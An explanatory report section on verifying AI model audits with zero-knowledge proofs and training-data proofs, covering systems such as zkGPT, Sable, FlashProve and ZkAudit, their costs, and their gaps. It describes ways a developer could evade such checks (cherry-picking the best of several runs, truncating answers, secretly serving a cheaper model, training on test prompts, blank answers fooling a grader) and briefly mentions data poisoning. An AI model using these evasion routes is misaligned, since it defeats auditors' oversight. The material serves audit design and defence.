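A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on special hardware. The developer first commits to its weights by publishing a fingerprint of them. Its software then turns the model's calculation into a huge set of equations that all hold only if every step is correct. It uses random checks on those equations to produce the proof, a file that anyone can verify without the weights.

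South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, show how to turn this into an evaluation. In the invented case:

1. The developer commits to the weights.
2. The auditor sends the 10,000 prompts.
3. The developer runs the model and makes a proof for each answer, showing that the committed weights produced it.
4. The developer either hands over the answers with their proofs or keeps the answers and adds a further proof that an agreed marking program counted 40 harmful ones.
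5. The auditor verifies the proofs.
6. A customer who later doubts an answer can challenge the developer to prove that it came from the same weights.

Unlike in an enclave, the developer sees the auditor's prompts, so it has to commit to the weights first. Otherwise it could train the model to pass before committing. Even if it commits first, the auditor can't use those prompts for a surprise test of the next version.

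Withholding the answers in step 4 protects the developer from rivals who might train a copy on them. But South and colleagues note that publishing the answers lets others look for problems that the overall score hides, such as a facial recognition system working best on white men. An auditor should ask for the answers unless the answers themselves are dangerous.

#### Early results

The first proofs were extremely slow to produce. South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds, about 46 minutes, to prove a single run of nanoGPT, a toy language model with 250,000 parameters. A language model runs once for every token it writes, so proving even 10,000 one-token answers would have taken 322 days on one machine. Checking a proof took less than three seconds.

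*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, a system that can prove an answer to any computable question about committed data and weights. The team tested it on image classifiers and a small film recommender. One audit used random samples to check whether the recommender ranked an item lower than it should, as a platform might do to censor it. Estimating the item's position to within 5 percentage points took 600 samples and cost $0.42, while estimating it to within 1 point took 14,979 samples and cost $10.59. By the formula the team used, both estimates hold with 90% confidence.

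A more ambitious audit, which examined how the recommendations would have changed with different training inputs, cost $8,456. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare this with the $13 million average cost of a financial audit at a large US company. The comparison favors their system because the $8,456 covers only one question about a small model.

#### Current models and costs

Proofs have since reached much larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for a run of Llama-2-7B with zkLLM, a system from 2024. Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, present a faster method for GPT-2. In November 2026, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reported results for his own system and compared it with zkGPT and FlashProve, a system from Anthropic:

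| System | Model | Parameters | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | About 0.1 billion | About 22 seconds on an ordinary processor | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

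Proving a 4,096-token request with Sable costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. Proofs for 10,000 exchanges of that length, counting both prompt and answer, would take one GPU about 10.7 days and cost about $640. If another model of similar size graded the answers, proving its work too could double the cost. If cost rose in proportion to model size, the proofs for a model ten times larger would cost about $6,400, a small fraction of the $300,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate for even the cheapest audits.

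The computing required is therefore no longer the main reason to reject proofs for a test of this size. But Sable suits only models whose weights are already public. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs, or two runs of the invented test, would leak a closed model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights and would need about 26 GPU-hours for 10,000 windows of 1,024 tokens, but by default each proof checks just one token. It can also check every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard.

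#### Best of five

A proof that a model produced an answer doesn't show that the model usually answers that way, because chat models choose words partly at random. Suppose a prompt gets a harmful answer half the time. A developer that runs it three times has a seven-in-eight chance of getting at least one harmless answer. The developer can then show auditors only that answer, with a valid proof that its model wrote it.

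Sable prevents this by deriving the random choices from a number that the client supplies. Each prompt then has one correct answer, so repeating the test gives the same result. When a developer is suspected of publishing its best run, this is better evidence than a native log, which can't rule out unlogged runs.

According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check these random choices, and it accepts a truncated reply as complete. A developer could cut off the dangerous half of an answer and still get a valid proof. FlashProve competes with Solberg's own system, though he also credits it with smaller proofs and with hiding the weights.

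#### The proved model and the deployed model

A proof requires exact integer arithmetic, but developers usually run their models in floating point, where rounding can vary with the software and batch size. These systems therefore prove the output of an integer copy of the model. Sable's copy of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely next token as the original in 86.3% of positions. On two larger-scale tests with Qwen3 models, one of them MMLU, the copies scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. Similar exam scores don't guarantee a similar rate of harmful answers, so the auditor should compare both versions on the same prompts.

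The difference also makes challenges harder to use on a live service. Suppose the developer secretly sends 1% of customers' requests to a cheaper model. Proofs for 300 random replies would have a 95% chance of catching this, at a cost of about $19 with Sable. But *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that a floating-point model will eventually diverge from its integer copy, so an honest developer may be unable to prove a genuine reply. The challenges work properly only if customers get the integer version too.

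Song, an independent researcher, proposes checking a random sample of the floating-point calculations the service actually performed, with an allowance for rounding. At the default settings, a provider could still skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens in every answer. That may be good enough to catch a company that quietly serves a cheaper model. It would be useless for the 0.4% claim, because replacing a few sentences can make a harmful answer harmless. Reducing the tolerance to 10% would multiply the proving work by about 6.6, and a 10% change could still hide a dangerous instruction.

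Other methods also save time by checking only part of the work. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves the computation in randomly chosen layers, and scaled to a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in a single run. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to a calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, but its proofs include some of the model's weights, so it would be a poor choice for a closed model.

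Proofs for agents, which use other software as they work, are harder still. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) warn that a provider could invent the results of a tool call, which a proof of the model's calculation doesn't cover. For example, a proof could show that a model responded correctly to a web page even if the provider had made up the page.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for occasional audits whose evidence someone may want to recheck later without trusting any hardware. It prefers enclaves or sampled proofs for large volumes of requests. That division is sensible, but anyone checking a proof still relies on the cryptography and on the proving software, which can contain bugs. FlashProve's developers proved the soundness of its protocol in Lean, a program for checking mathematics, but only tested the code that runs the protocol.

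### Proofs about training data

The 0.4% figure would mean little if the developer had trained the model on the test prompts. To check this without searching the training data, which the newspapers did at OpenAI, an auditor needs other evidence of what the model was trained on.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier of which data produced a model. One of the paper's methods makes the developer commit to the random seed for training in advance, so it can't choose a convenient one afterwards. Another relies on models temporarily overfitting to what they have just learned. If saved copies of the model predict certain text unusually well for a short period of training, the model probably saw that text shortly before. The procedures caught a wide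 variety of attacks, including all known attacks from earlier research on proving that training took place.

These are statistical checks, and whoever runs them needs access to the data and the model. ZkAudit goes further by proving how the model was trained. The developer commits to a dataset, takes the order of the examples from a public source of randomness, and proves each update to the weights. The developer can then prove facts about the dataset without revealing it. In one trial, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues proved, for $108, that they had compared each of 1,020 training images with a copyright holder's work. A similar check could compare the training data with 10,000 test prompts, but the result would depend on the similarity threshold, and a developer that had trained on reworded prompts might pass.

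Proving the training of a modern language model is much harder. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes training as orders of magnitude more complex to prove than inference. For image classifiers, ZkAudit took between 47.5 and 328 seconds to prove a single training step on one image, depending on arithmetic precision. *VeriLoRA* (2025) reports proving times of 122 to 249 seconds for fine-tuning on models with up to 13 billion parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 130.6 seconds per 512 tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving a training run of one trillion tokens would take about 8,000 years on the same hardware, so a verifier can realistically check only a sample.

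ZkAudit doesn't protect against data poisoning, in which someone plants examples that teach the model bad behaviour. It also reveals the model's architecture, which developers such as Anthropic don't want to show even to METR's embedded team. A proof that certain prompts were absent from the dataset doesn't rule out other ways of preparing for a test, such as training on questions of the same type.

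### Questions that nobody wrote down

All of these methods check only what someone specified in advance. If the marking program treats blank answers as harmless, 2,000 of them would lower a model's measured rate of harmful answers, and both an enclave and a zero-knowledge proof would certify the result. Anyone who scrolled through the log for five minutes would notice the blank answers.

An auditor can reduce this risk by asking for descriptive counts before she asks for the rate. In the invented case, she could request the number of errors and of blank, repeated and very short answers, along with the distribution of answer lengths. If 2,000 answers have no text, she can investigate before anyone certifies the result. She would still need some idea of what might go wrong, so she should read at least a small random sample in full, on the developer's premises if necessary.

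No computation on the weights can show whether managers saw the five runs before approving the release, or whether an engineer objected. An auditor still needs documents and interviews to check either point.
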